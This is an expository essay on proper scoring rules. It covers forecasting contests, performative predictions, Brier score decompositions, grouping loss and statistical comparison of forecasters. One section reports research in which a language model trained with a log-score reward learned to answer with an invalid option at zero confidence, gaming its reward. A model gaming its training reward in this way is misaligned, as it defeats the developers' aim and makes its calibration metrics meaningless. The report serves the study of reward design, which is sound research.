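- If the bonus requires a score of 0.25 or better, an honest report earns it only if it rains. A report of 50% earns it for certain.

Paying every forecaster in proportion to their score avoids these problems, but organizers often prefer a single prize because it attracts more attention and is simpler to pay. Witkowski and colleagues prove that such a contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy only if the choice of winner depends partly on chance, not just on the forecasts and outcomes.

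Their solution is a lottery called ELF. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score).

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she can improve her chance of winning only by improving her own expected score. In the example above, the forecaster with an 80% credence now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.9% if she reports 91%. For several events, the organizer averages each forecaster's chances across them and holds one draw.

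However, the best forecaster often loses. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time, however poor the others are. A variant, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But both the accuracy guarantee and the incentive for honesty require independent events, which rules out, for example, the results of one election in fifty states. The scoring rule must also be bounded, which rules out the log score.

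I-ELF can also need very many events. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that the original analysis required about a million events to guarantee that the winner among 100 forecasters had an average excess loss within 0.1 of the best. This standard is loose, because someone who says 50% when the true probability is 80% has an excess loss of only 0.09. The Kaggle basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

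Frongillo and colleagues improved the bound, so that the number of events needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters instead of its square. They also showed that contests need far fewer events if they require only approximate honesty. In their alternative, each forecaster's chance of winning changes gradually with their total score, so a small change in a report can't decide the contest. Forecasters then never benefit from reporting a probability far from their credence, and the number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, the same rate as if everyone were already honest.

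### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

Paying forecasters their scores in money encourages honesty if they care only about the average payment. But most people also dislike risk, and a report near 50% makes the payment less variable. Consider someone paid $1 minus the Brier score, whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. If their credence is 80%, they do best by reporting about 74%.

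The standard remedy is to pay forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, compare the forecaster's error with a random number and award the prize if the error is smaller. With the Brier score and a random number between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is 1 minus the score. Because the forecaster either wins the prize or gets nothing, risk-averse and risk-seeking people should both want the highest chance of winning, which they get by reporting honestly.

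In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested whether people behave this way. They told University of Pittsburgh students the probability that a red urn had been selected over a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and asked them to report that probability for a chance to win $8. Since the students had been given the correct answer, the experimenters could identify every misreport. About 60 students took part in each version, over ten rounds, and all learned that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else the students knew.

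| Information about the incentives | Misreports overall | Misreports when the stated chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentives nearly doubled the rate of misreporting. Misreports in the first version leaned towards 50%, but this lean disappeared when the experimenters withheld the numbers. In another version, students learned the numbers gradually from feedback after each round, and their rate of misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

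Students may have misreported because moving towards 50% adds more to the chance of winning in one case than it takes away in the other. With an 80% chance of red, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%. The gain of 15 points is larger than the loss of 5, but red is four times as likely as blue, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. One student stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. The calculator helped somewhat, which suggests that some students misreported partly because they had difficulty combining the two chances. Students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

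*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias by reanalyzing the original data, not by running a new experiment. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded in their review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the most popular payment schemes for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

One response is to tell people that honesty pays but leave out the numbers. Only one of the 60 students who were told this without the numbers asked for the details afterwards. This seems workable for a short experiment, but professional forecasters who are paid regularly will learn the numbers from experience, as the students with feedback did. Professionals would also have more practice and probably more money at stake, so their bias may differ in size from the students'.

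### Dividing by a baseline's score

Forecasters often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of their score to a simple baseline's score, so higher is better. The baseline might forecast the historical frequency of rain every day. If the evaluator calculates the baseline's score from the same events, the divisor depends on what happens, and the skill score is no longer proper.

The distortion is easiest to see for a single day. Where it rains on one day in ten, the baseline forecast is 10%, which has a Brier score of 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's makes an error on a dry day count 81 times as much as the same error on a wet day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 1 in 82, or about 1.2%.

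Over many days, the total divisor varies less, so the distortion shrinks. If this day is one of 100, and each of the others independently has a 10% chance of rain, the best report is about 47.5%. The distortion may be tolerable in a long record, but it is easy to avoid. Subtracting the baseline's score leaves the rule proper, because the forecaster can't affect what the evaluator subtracts. ELF subtracts the other forecasters' scores for the same reason. Dividing by a constant chosen in advance is also safe, and so is dividing by the score of a baseline that always forecasts 50%, since that score is 0.25 whether or not it rains.

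A fixed divisor still doesn't make scores from different places comparable. MacKay points out that rescaling also changes the penalty for a given error. The penalty for an error of ten percentage points is 0.11 after division by 0.09, the baseline's expected score in the dry place, but 0.04 after division by 0.25, its expected score in a place where it rains half the time.

### Forecasts that change the event

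A forecast of a bank run may cause depositors to withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can influence the outcome in this way, the report with the best expected score generally differs from the event's probability once that report is made.

Suppose that a forecast of q makes the probability of a run 0.225 + 0.25q, so each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. The only honest forecast is 30%, because publishing it makes the probability exactly 30%. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecast of 20% makes the probability 27.5%, and its expected score is

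0.275 × 0.725 + (0.20 − 0.275)² = 0.199 + 0.006 = 0.205.

This is better than the honest score, and no other report does better. The forecaster can reduce the "irreducible" loss by pushing the event's probability away from 50%, which makes the event more predictable. That gain outweighs the loss from a small inaccuracy. With twice as much influence and the same honest forecast, the best report is 0%, after which a run happens 15% of the time.

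Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the first example this limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, exactly the gap between 20% and 27.5%. They also show that, for yes-or-no events, other proper rules can make the gap arbitrarily small. These rules are impractical because they must penalize a given error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

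Honesty may not be enough either. In another of their examples, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make itself true. The Brier score gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected score, 0.09, so a forecaster who considers only the score has no reason to prefer the one that makes the bank likely to survive.

One remedy is to have the forecaster ignore the forecast's influence on the outcome. The forecaster publishes a report, treats the resulting probability as fixed, and reports that probability next. In the first bank example, reports that start at 20% move to 27.5%, 29.4% and 29.8%, and settle at 30%. Some ways of training computer models work like this. The procedure works only if the forecaster can forecast repeatedly, and if several different forecasts would each be accurate once published, the starting point may determine which one the reports reach. *Scoring Rules for Performative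 Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead constructs a class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model where audits are possible.

### Paying for effort

Small errors barely affect a proper score. In the urn experiment, being off by ten percentage points cost only 8 cents on average. So even when honesty is optimal, a forecaster may have little reason to spend a day improving an estimate from 60% to 65%.

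In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) study this problem with a coin whose probability of heads, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster can make practice tosses, at a fixed cost each, before predicting one scored toss. After n practice tosses, the expected excess loss under the Brier score is roughly p(1 − p)/n. One more toss reduces it by about p(1 − p)/n², so the forecaster stops when that gain falls to the cost of a toss. If p is 0.5 and a toss costs 0.0001 on the scale of the Brier score, the forecaster stops after about 50 tosses, when the estimate is typically off by 7 percentage points.

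Paying more helps only slowly. Multiplying the stakes by 16 makes the forecaster toss the coin four times as often, which halves the error.

Neyman and colleagues ask which rule buys the most precision for a given budget. To make the comparison fair, they scale every rule so that a perfectly informed forecaster earns the same average reward and one who never tosses the coin earns nothing. They then derive an index that gives the expected error when tosses are cheap:

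∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/w(x)]^(1/4) dx.

Here w(x) is the rule's weight at probability x, as in Schervish's theorem, after the scaling. A lower index means a smaller error. The index is about 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.296 for the spherical score. The best possible rule has an index of about 0.253.

The log score's error is therefore within about 3% of the smallest achievable, while the Brier score's is about 11% above it. Because extra pay improves precision so slowly, a client using the Brier score would have to pay roughly 50% more to match the best rule. But both the log score and the best rule can leave a forecaster owing an unlimited amount after an event they considered nearly impossible, and few people would accept that in a contract. The ranking also depends on the coin model, which assumes that every probability is equally likely at the start and that every piece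 of evidence costs the same.

### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise its average reward. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages guessing. The model's stated confidence also has no effect on the reward. A proper score can give the model an incentive to state its confidence honestly, even though the only label is whether the answer was right.

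Reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the training data contain the correct option for every question and the model assigns each option a probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that applying the scoring rule directly to those probabilities leads to the same optimum with less noise. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when developers can check only the answer the model gave.

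Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method called RLCR for this situation. The model writes an answer and a confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. This gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

The reward for being right is an outside stake like the one that distorted the consultant's forecasts, but it doesn't distort the model's confidence because it doesn't depend on q. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model still does best to report confidence p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

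The log score is also proper, but it fails in this role. If a model has probability p of answering correctly and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p minus the entropy, which is negative when p is below about 65%. Below that threshold, the model does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which always earns 0.

Damani and colleagues observed this in a toy task where a model had to predict the next option. When trained with the log score, the model answered −1, an invalid option, with zero confidence on nearly every question.

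| Score used in the reward | Answers right | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Log | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. Both the calibration error and the Brier score look perfect for the model that had learned to give up, so they are meaningless without the accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score made real predictions, and its confidence was about right on average. But its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because a model that was right 34.4% of the time and always stated a confidence of 34.4% would have had a Brier score of 0.226.

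*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the Brier score's success to its being bounded, but the size of the penalty also matters. If developers doubled the Brier penalty, an honest attempt by a model with a 40% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, and giving up would again be the better choice. With a weight of 1 or less, an honest attempt is always better. Reducing the weight on the log score makes the problem rarer but never eliminates it for very hard questions.

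Some newer rewards aren't proper, so a model trained on them doesn't necessarily have an incentive to state its real chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes one that penalizes the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and another that rewards the model for ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

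## Reading an average score

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain on each of 100 days and gets an average Brier score of 0.20. By the Brier identity, this score estimates the average irreducible loss, p(1 − p), plus the average excess loss, (q − p)². Better forecasting could remove only the excess loss, and the outcomes alone don't show how large it is.

The whole 0.20 could be irreducible. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated outcomes from chosen true probabilities. When those probabilities clustered loosely around 50%, forecasts that matched them exactly had a median score of 0.20. But a forecaster who gave the actual weather about 55% each day would also score 0.20, and if every day was certain to be wet or certain to be dry, all of that score would be excess loss.

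Chance also affects the average score. In Hoessly's simulation, the middle 95% of scores for perfect forecasts ran from 0.18 to 0.22 with 300 events and from 0.19 to 0.21 with 1,000.

A forecaster gets a score of 0 only by saying 0% or 100% every time and always being right. Someone who reports the true probabilities can't do that if even one of them lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 is not the sign of a perfect forecaster. In medical prediction, Hoessly would treat it as a likely sign of an error.

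### Two worlds with the same weather

In one hypothetical world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, half the days are certain to be wet and half are certain to be dry. A coin toss long ago settled which days are which, and nobody has recorded anything that would let a forecaster tell them apart beforehand.

Any particular sequence of wet and dry days has the same probability in both worlds, so even a thousand years of records would not show which world they came from. A forecaster who says 50% every day scores 0.25 in both. In the first world nobody could do better, so the excess loss is 0. In the second, someone who knew how the coin had landed would score 0, so the excess loss is 0.25.

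*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses a world in between, in which half the cases have a probability of 90% and half have 10%.

| True probabilities | Score of a constant 50% forecast | Irreducible loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average irreducible loss is the average of p minus the average of p². The share of wet days estimates the average of p, but nothing in the record estimates the average of p². Squaring the outcomes doesn't help, because it leaves every 0 and 1 unchanged.

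On the evidential reading of p, the probability of rain in the second world really was 50%, given what anyone could have known, and the excess loss relative to that information is 0. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, for every proper score, loss is irreducible only relative to a stated body of information. If a weather station starts recording a useful new variable, some of the previously irreducible loss becomes excess loss, even though the forecasts and the weather are the same. How much a forecaster could improve therefore depends on what information the forecaster is assumed to have.

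The irreducible loss can't be more than f(1 − f), where f is the average true probability, and it reaches that limit only if every event has the same probability. The share of events that happened estimates f, so we can estimate the limit from the outcomes. If it rains on 10% of days, the irreducible loss is at most 0.09, so a forecaster whose score settles at 0.20 over a long record has an excess loss of at least 0.11. If it rains on 40% of days, the limit is 0.24, so a score of 0.20 could come from perfect forecasts.

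### Events that share a probability

Two draws from the same p would let us estimate p(1 − p), which a single draw does not, because the chance that both events happen is p². Lai and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate p(1 − p) from one observation without some assumption about how the probabilities are related. They propose assuming that the events fall into groups of at least two, and that all events in a group have the same probability. Banks already sort their loans in a similar way, and international rules require at least seven risk groups for borrowers who have not defaulted.

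If a share ȳ of the n events in a group happened, the estimate of p(1 − p) for that group is

v = nȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1).

For each group, v is half the share of pairs whose outcomes differ. Two events with the same p have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), so v equals p(1 − p) on average. The *adjusted Brier score* is the ordinary average score minus the average of v, with each group weighted by its size. It estimates the average excess loss directly.

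Take a group of ten events, each with a forecast of 60%, of which three happened:

- The Brier score is (3 × 0.16 + 7 × 0.36)/10 = 0.30.
- The estimated irreducible loss is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7/9 = 0.233. (Of the 45 pairs, 21 differ.)
- The adjusted Brier score is 0.30 − 0.233 = 0.067.

Squaring the gap between the forecast and the observed 30% would give 0.09. On average, this method overestimates the excess loss, because the observed share differs from p by chance. The adjustment allows for this, but it can subtract too much. If the forecast had been 40%, the Brier score would have been 0.22 and the adjusted score −0.013, although an excess loss can't be negative.

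Ten events are too few for a precise estimate. If p was 30%, the excess loss of the 60% forecasts was 0.09, and the adjusted score also has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The errors average out over many groups. Lai and colleagues derive a standard error for the adjusted score, which requires at least three events per group. In their simulation of 300 forecasts in groups of 15, this standard error was about 18% too large on average, making it conservative.

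The more serious problem is that the events in a group may have different probabilities. Suppose that five of the ten events had a probability of 10% and the other five had 50%. The true average of p(1 − p) is 0.17, but v averages 0.214. The difference is the variance of the events' probabilities (with n − 1 in the divisor). Lai and colleagues prove that unequal probabilities push the estimate upwards in large samples. This is harmless when v is used to calculate a margin of error, because it only makes the margin wider than necessary. But the adjusted Brier score subtracts v, so the overestimate makes the forecaster look better than they are. In this example, the 60% forecasts have a true excess loss of 0.13, but their adjusted score averages 0.086.

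In both worlds, an evaluator who treats all the days as one group will find an adjusted score of about 0 for the constant 50% forecast. That score is correct in the first world but wrong by 0.25 in the second. The result depends on the assumption about groups, which the evaluator can't confirm from the outcomes.

Some data sets have repeated draws for every case. In CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, about 50 people labeled each picture. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, study how to use such labels to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, which is closely related to the irreducible loss. They prove that, with 50 labels per picture, the estimate for a two-class version of this collection is too low by less than 0.003 on average. An earlier bound allowed an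 error of up to 0.557.

However, the draws have to come from the right p. When Ushio and colleagues put these labels into the formula, the estimated lowest possible error rate was higher than the rate an existing model had achieved. The likely reason is that the 50 people saw pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the original labels effectively described the full-size versions, so the repeated labels measured the uncertainty of a harder task.

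### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

Weather forecasts come with no repeated draws, but forecasters often use the same number many times. The meteorologist Allan Murphy used this in 1973 to split the average Brier score into three terms. Let f be the share of all events that happened. For each forecast value q, let w be the share of events that received it and g the share of those that happened. Then

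average Brier score = f(1 − f) − Σ w(g − f)² + Σ w(q − g)².

The first term is the *uncertainty*, which is the score of someone who always forecasts f. The next is the *resolution*, which grows as the forecaster better separates events that happen often from events that happen rarely. The last is the *reliability*, which measures error despite its name and is 0 if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the record. This means that, for every probability q the forecaster used, exactly a share q of the events given that probability happened.

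The table gives a possible record for the forecaster with a score of 0.20. It rained on 40 of the 100 days.

| Forecast (q) | Days | Wet days | Share wet (g) | (g − 0.4)² | (q − g)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 20% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Weighted average | | | | 0.048 | 0.008 |

The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and 0.24 − 0.048 + 0.008 = 0.20. MacKay gives a short proof, which amounts to applying the Brier identity within each row, with g in place of p. The formula is exact only if all the events in a row received the same forecast.

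The split is more informative than the 0.20 alone. Always saying 40% would have scored 0.24. Telling the days apart lowered that by 0.048, and misstating the chances raised it by 0.008. If the forecaster had said 10%, 30%, 40% and 70% instead, the score would have been 0.192, but those figures are chosen in hindsight. With these forecasts and 100 days, a forecaster whose probabilities were all correct would show a reliability of about 0.007 by chance alone, so 0.008 is no evidence of miscalibration. Chance inflates the resolution in the same way.

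*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to every strictly proper score. Under the log score, the same 100 days have an uncertainty of 0.673, a resolution of 0.107 and a reliability of 0.021, for an average score of 0.587. Bröcker also shows that a better-informed forecaster always has at least as much resolution in expectation, but can still have the worse score if their probabilities are badly calibrated. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly reliable and has no resolution.

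A forecaster who improves only slightly on the uncertainty may still be useful. Hoessly based one simulation on a US health survey in which 7% of people had osteoporosis, and set each person's true risk from characteristics such as age and weight. Perfect forecasts of those risks beat the constant forecast by only about 0.011, because most of the risks were close together. In another simulation, with 300 events and true probabilities between 0 and 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse than the observed frequency about 6% of the time.

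A low average score doesn't show good calibration either. Hoessly compared forecasts that were all 10 points too high with forecasts that were randomly 10 points too high or too low. When the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1, both sets had a median score of 0.176, but the first was about 9.5 points too high on average and the second had no average bias. Anyone can detect this kind of bias by comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened, without knowing any individual p.

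### Grouping loss

After correcting the forecasts in the table, a loss of 0.192 remains, and it is tempting to call this irreducible. But each row may mix different kinds of day. The 30 days with a forecast of 80%, of which 70% were wet, could all have had a 70% chance of rain, or some could have had 90% and others 50%. The loss from giving one forecast to cases with different true probabilities is the *grouping loss*. For the Brier score, it is the variance of p among cases with the same forecast, averaged over the forecasts. In expectation,

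average Brier score = reliability + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The excess loss is the sum of the reliability and the grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer test that assigns a 60% risk to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The test is calibrated, yet everyone in one half of the group could have cancer and only 20% of the other half. The grouping loss would then be 0.4² = 0.16. A constant 50% forecast in the second of the two worlds is a more extreme case, with a reliability of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.25.

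Recalibration, replacing each forecast with the frequency that actually follows it, can't reduce this loss because it still gives all the 80% days the same forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that the forecaster has to use more information to tell the cases apart. Lai and colleagues' adjusted score also misses the grouping loss if the evaluator groups cases by forecast, because the estimate of irreducible loss then includes the variation in p. Ushio and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, treating calibrated probabilities as the true ones when calculating the lowest possible error rate. In the second world, that would put the lowest error rate at 50% when it is really 0.

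Comparing days within a row gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. Suppose the wind was westerly on 15 of the 30 days with a forecast of 80%, and that 13 of those were wet, compared with 8 of the other 15. The frequencies are 87% and 53%, each about 17 points from the row's 70%, so the variance between the two halves is 0.028. Some of that is chance, since even identical days rarely split evenly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derived a correction for this, which removes 0.006 and leaves 0.022. The row covers 30% of the record, so it adds about 0.007 to the estimated grouping loss overall. The estimate is rough because there are so few days. It is a lower bound because the westerly days may also differ from one another, and comparing the two halves doesn't measure those differences.

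Perez-Lebel and colleagues use an algorithm to search for the most revealing split. The algorithm would find some difference even in pure noise, so they use half of the data to choose the split and the other half to measure the difference. They also correct for rows that cover a range of forecasts, say 75% to 85%, because part of the variation in p within such a row comes from differences between the forecasts themselves and isn't grouping loss.

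They applied the method to 15 image-recognition models. On paintings, toys, origami and other unusual renditions of familiar objects, most of the models had substantial grouping loss, which remained after recalibration. On ordinary photographs, they found little or none. They also tested a language model that sorted questions by topic, and found grouping loss on topics it had not trained on but no evidence of it on the others.

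A finding of "little or none" doesn't rule out a large true value, because the method gives no upper limit. A low estimate may only mean that nobody tried the right split. In the second world, the estimate would always be about 0, because no recorded feature separates the wet days from the dry ones.

An average error can also be small when the errors for some groups are large. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small language model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistently it answered. Overall, its confidence was close to the share of right answers. The match was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss for birth dates was only about a sixth of the calibration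 loss, which was also small.

Whether grouping loss matters in practice depends on the decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculate the least and the most it can cost someone who acts on recalibrated forecasts. Consider a farmer whose frost forecasts of 60% cover an equal mixture of nights with a 100% chance and nights with a 20% chance. If protection costs half the crop's value, the farmer will buy it every time. That is a mistake on the 20% nights, and it wastes an average of 0.15 of the crop's value over all these nights. Knowing only the 60% frequency and the grouping loss of 0.16, the farmer could work out that the cost is at least

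0.16 − (1 − 0.6) × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.12.

If protection costs only a tenth of the crop's value, it is worth buying on both kinds of night, so the same grouping loss has no financial effect.

### The score that the forecasts predict

A forecaster who believes their stated probability q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q) on that forecast. Averaging q(1 − q) over the record gives the average score they should have expected. For the 100 days in the table, the expected score is 0.164, and the actual score is 0.20.

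For a single event, the actual score minus the predicted score equals (y − q)(1 − 2q). If q is the true probability, this difference has a mean of zero and a variance of q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)². In 1986, David Spiegelhalter turned the comparison into a significance test by dividing the total difference by its standard deviation. Here the average score differs from its predicted value by 0.036, and the standard deviation of that difference is 0.021, so the actual score is about 1.7 standard deviations worse than predicted. This is weak evidence of overconfidence.

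*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* explains how to interpret the difference between a forecaster's actual and predicted scores. If the actual score is worse than the predicted one, the forecaster is usually overconfident or on the wrong side of 50%. If it is better, the forecaster is on the right side of 50% but too cautious. In the essay's simulations, overconfidence and underconfidence strongly affected the predicted score, while random errors mostly made the actual score worse.

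A match does not prove that a forecaster is calibrated or skilled. Replacing y with p in the formula gives the expected difference, (p − q)(1 − 2q), which is zero if q = p but also if q = 50%. Someone who says 50% every day without checking the weather will always match exactly, because the actual and expected scores are both 0.25. A forecaster who is overconfident about some events and underconfident about others can also match, because the errors cancel. Every calibrated forecaster should expect a match, whatever their grouping loss. The essay concludes that when both scores are high, the questions may be hard and the forecaster excellent, or the forecaster may be poor but not overconfident.

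The comparison would also create bad incentives. If an organizer rewarded forecasters for keeping the two scores close, a forecaster would win by saying 50% every time. If the organizer rewarded them for beating the predicted score, someone with a credence of 80% would do best by reporting 65%, halfway to 50%.

Lai and colleagues criticize Spiegelhalter's test because its null hypothesis is that every forecast equals the true probability, which no real forecaster achieves. With enough data, even a very good forecaster is likely to fail, and the failure is weak evidence of how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities. They also object that the test treats the forecasts as independent, whereas forecasters usually learn from earlier outcomes.

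### Scores from different questions

The irreducible loss depends on the questions, so a lower score on one set of questions doesn't mean better forecasting than a higher score on another. In Hoessly's simulations, 26% of one population smoked, and perfect forecasts of who smokes had a median score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were all 10 points too high scored 0.064.

Average scores from two question sets can mislead even when the same share of events happens in each. In Hoessly's example, that share is 50%. In one set, the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%, and forecasts with random errors of up to 20 percentage points score 0.179. In the other, the probabilities cluster loosely around 50%, and forecasts that match them exactly get a worse score, 0.200.

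Even within one set of questions, the mix of base rates affects how much each skill counts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10. The second forecaster's average is lower, and therefore better, although the first has achieved something much more remarkable.

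Forecasters who choose their own questions can lower their average Brier score by skipping the more uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone who wants a low average should skip any question whose irreducible loss is above their current average, even if they know the true probability exactly. With an average of 0.20, they should skip every question whose true probability is between about 28% and 72%.

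Scores can depend far more on the questions than on the forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) analyzed the Brier scores of seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share well, but with a gap this large, a modest change in the questions could easily outweigh a real difference between two models.

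One remedy is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty. ForecastBench, which ranks language models on forecasting questions, does this and then adds back the average difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The resulting adjusted score (a different calculation from the one Lai and colleagues propose) was its official measure until March 2026, when it switched to a rescaled version. Metaculus's peer score similarly compares each forecaster's log score with the average log score of the others on the same question.

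These adjustments make it fairer to compare people who answered different questions, but they don't recover the irreducible loss. When the estimate of difficulty comes from other forecasters' scores, it includes any mistakes they all made. If everyone in the second of the two worlds says 50%, every day will seem as hard to predict as a coin toss.

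## Testing whether one forecaster is better than another

Two forecasters who predict the same events face the same irreducible loss. Subtracting one average score from the other cancels that loss and leaves an estimate of the difference between their excess losses, even though nobody can estimate either excess loss on its own.

Take the two worlds with identical weather records, and suppose that forecaster A says 50% every day and forecaster B says 60%.

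| True probabilities | A's excess loss | B's excess loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

We can't tell from the record whether A is a perfect forecaster or a poor one, but A is better than B by 0.01 in either case.

### Linear equivalents

Lai and colleagues explain why this works. Under the Brier score, the excess loss is (p − q)² = p² − 2pq + q². The term p² is the same for every forecaster, so dropping it doesn't affect a comparison. The remainder, q² − 2pq, is called the *linear equivalent* of the excess loss because p appears only to the first power. Since the outcome y equals p on average, replacing p with y in a linear expression gives the right answer on average. This would fail for p², which can't be estimated from the outcomes.

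The difference between two forecasters' excess losses is

(q_A − p)² − (q_B − p)² = (q_A − q_B)(q_A + q_B − 2p).

With y in place of p, this is exactly the difference between their Brier scores. Suppose A says 60% and B says 70%. If it rains, A's score is worse by 0.07, and if it stays dry, A's score is better by 0.13. When the true probability is 70%, the average difference is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, which is A's excess loss of 0.01 minus B's of 0. When it is 50%, the average is −0.03, which is A's excess loss of 0.01 minus B's of 0.04. No single day produces either average, but over many days the average score difference converges on the average true difference, even if p changes every day.

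Every proper scoring rule has this property, because its excess loss is the expected score minus a term that depends only on p. For the log score, the linear equivalent is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The comparison holds only for the scoring rule used, since another proper rule may rank the same two forecasters in the opposite order.

The plain distance |q − p| is easier to interpret than its square, but Lai and colleagues point out that it has no linear equivalent. Suppose A always says 60%, B always says 70%, and it rains on 70% of days. If every day has a 70% chance of rain, B is exactly right and A is off by 10 points. If instead three quarters of the days have a 60% chance and the rest have a 100% chance, A is off by 10 points on average and B by 15. So B is closer to the truth in the first case and A is closer in the second. If the days can't be told apart in advance, nobody can tell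 from the record which case is real. The difference in average squared distance is 0.01 in B's favor in both cases.

More data can't solve this problem, because the expected value of any quantity calculated from a yes-or-no outcome is a straight-line function of the true probability p. The difference between the two forecasts' absolute distances from p bends at each forecast, so no such quantity can match it at every p. An evaluator can therefore estimate how much lower B's squared error is than A's, but not how many percentage points closer to p B is on average.

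### Putting an interval around the difference

The procedure is short enough for a spreadsheet:

1. Calculate both forecasters' Brier scores on every event they both predicted.
2. Subtract B's score from A's on each event and average the results. This is the score difference.
3. Square the gap between the two forecasts on each event, average the squares and take the square root. This is the typical gap.
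4. Divide the typical gap by the square root of the number of events. This is the largest the standard error can be.
5. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval.

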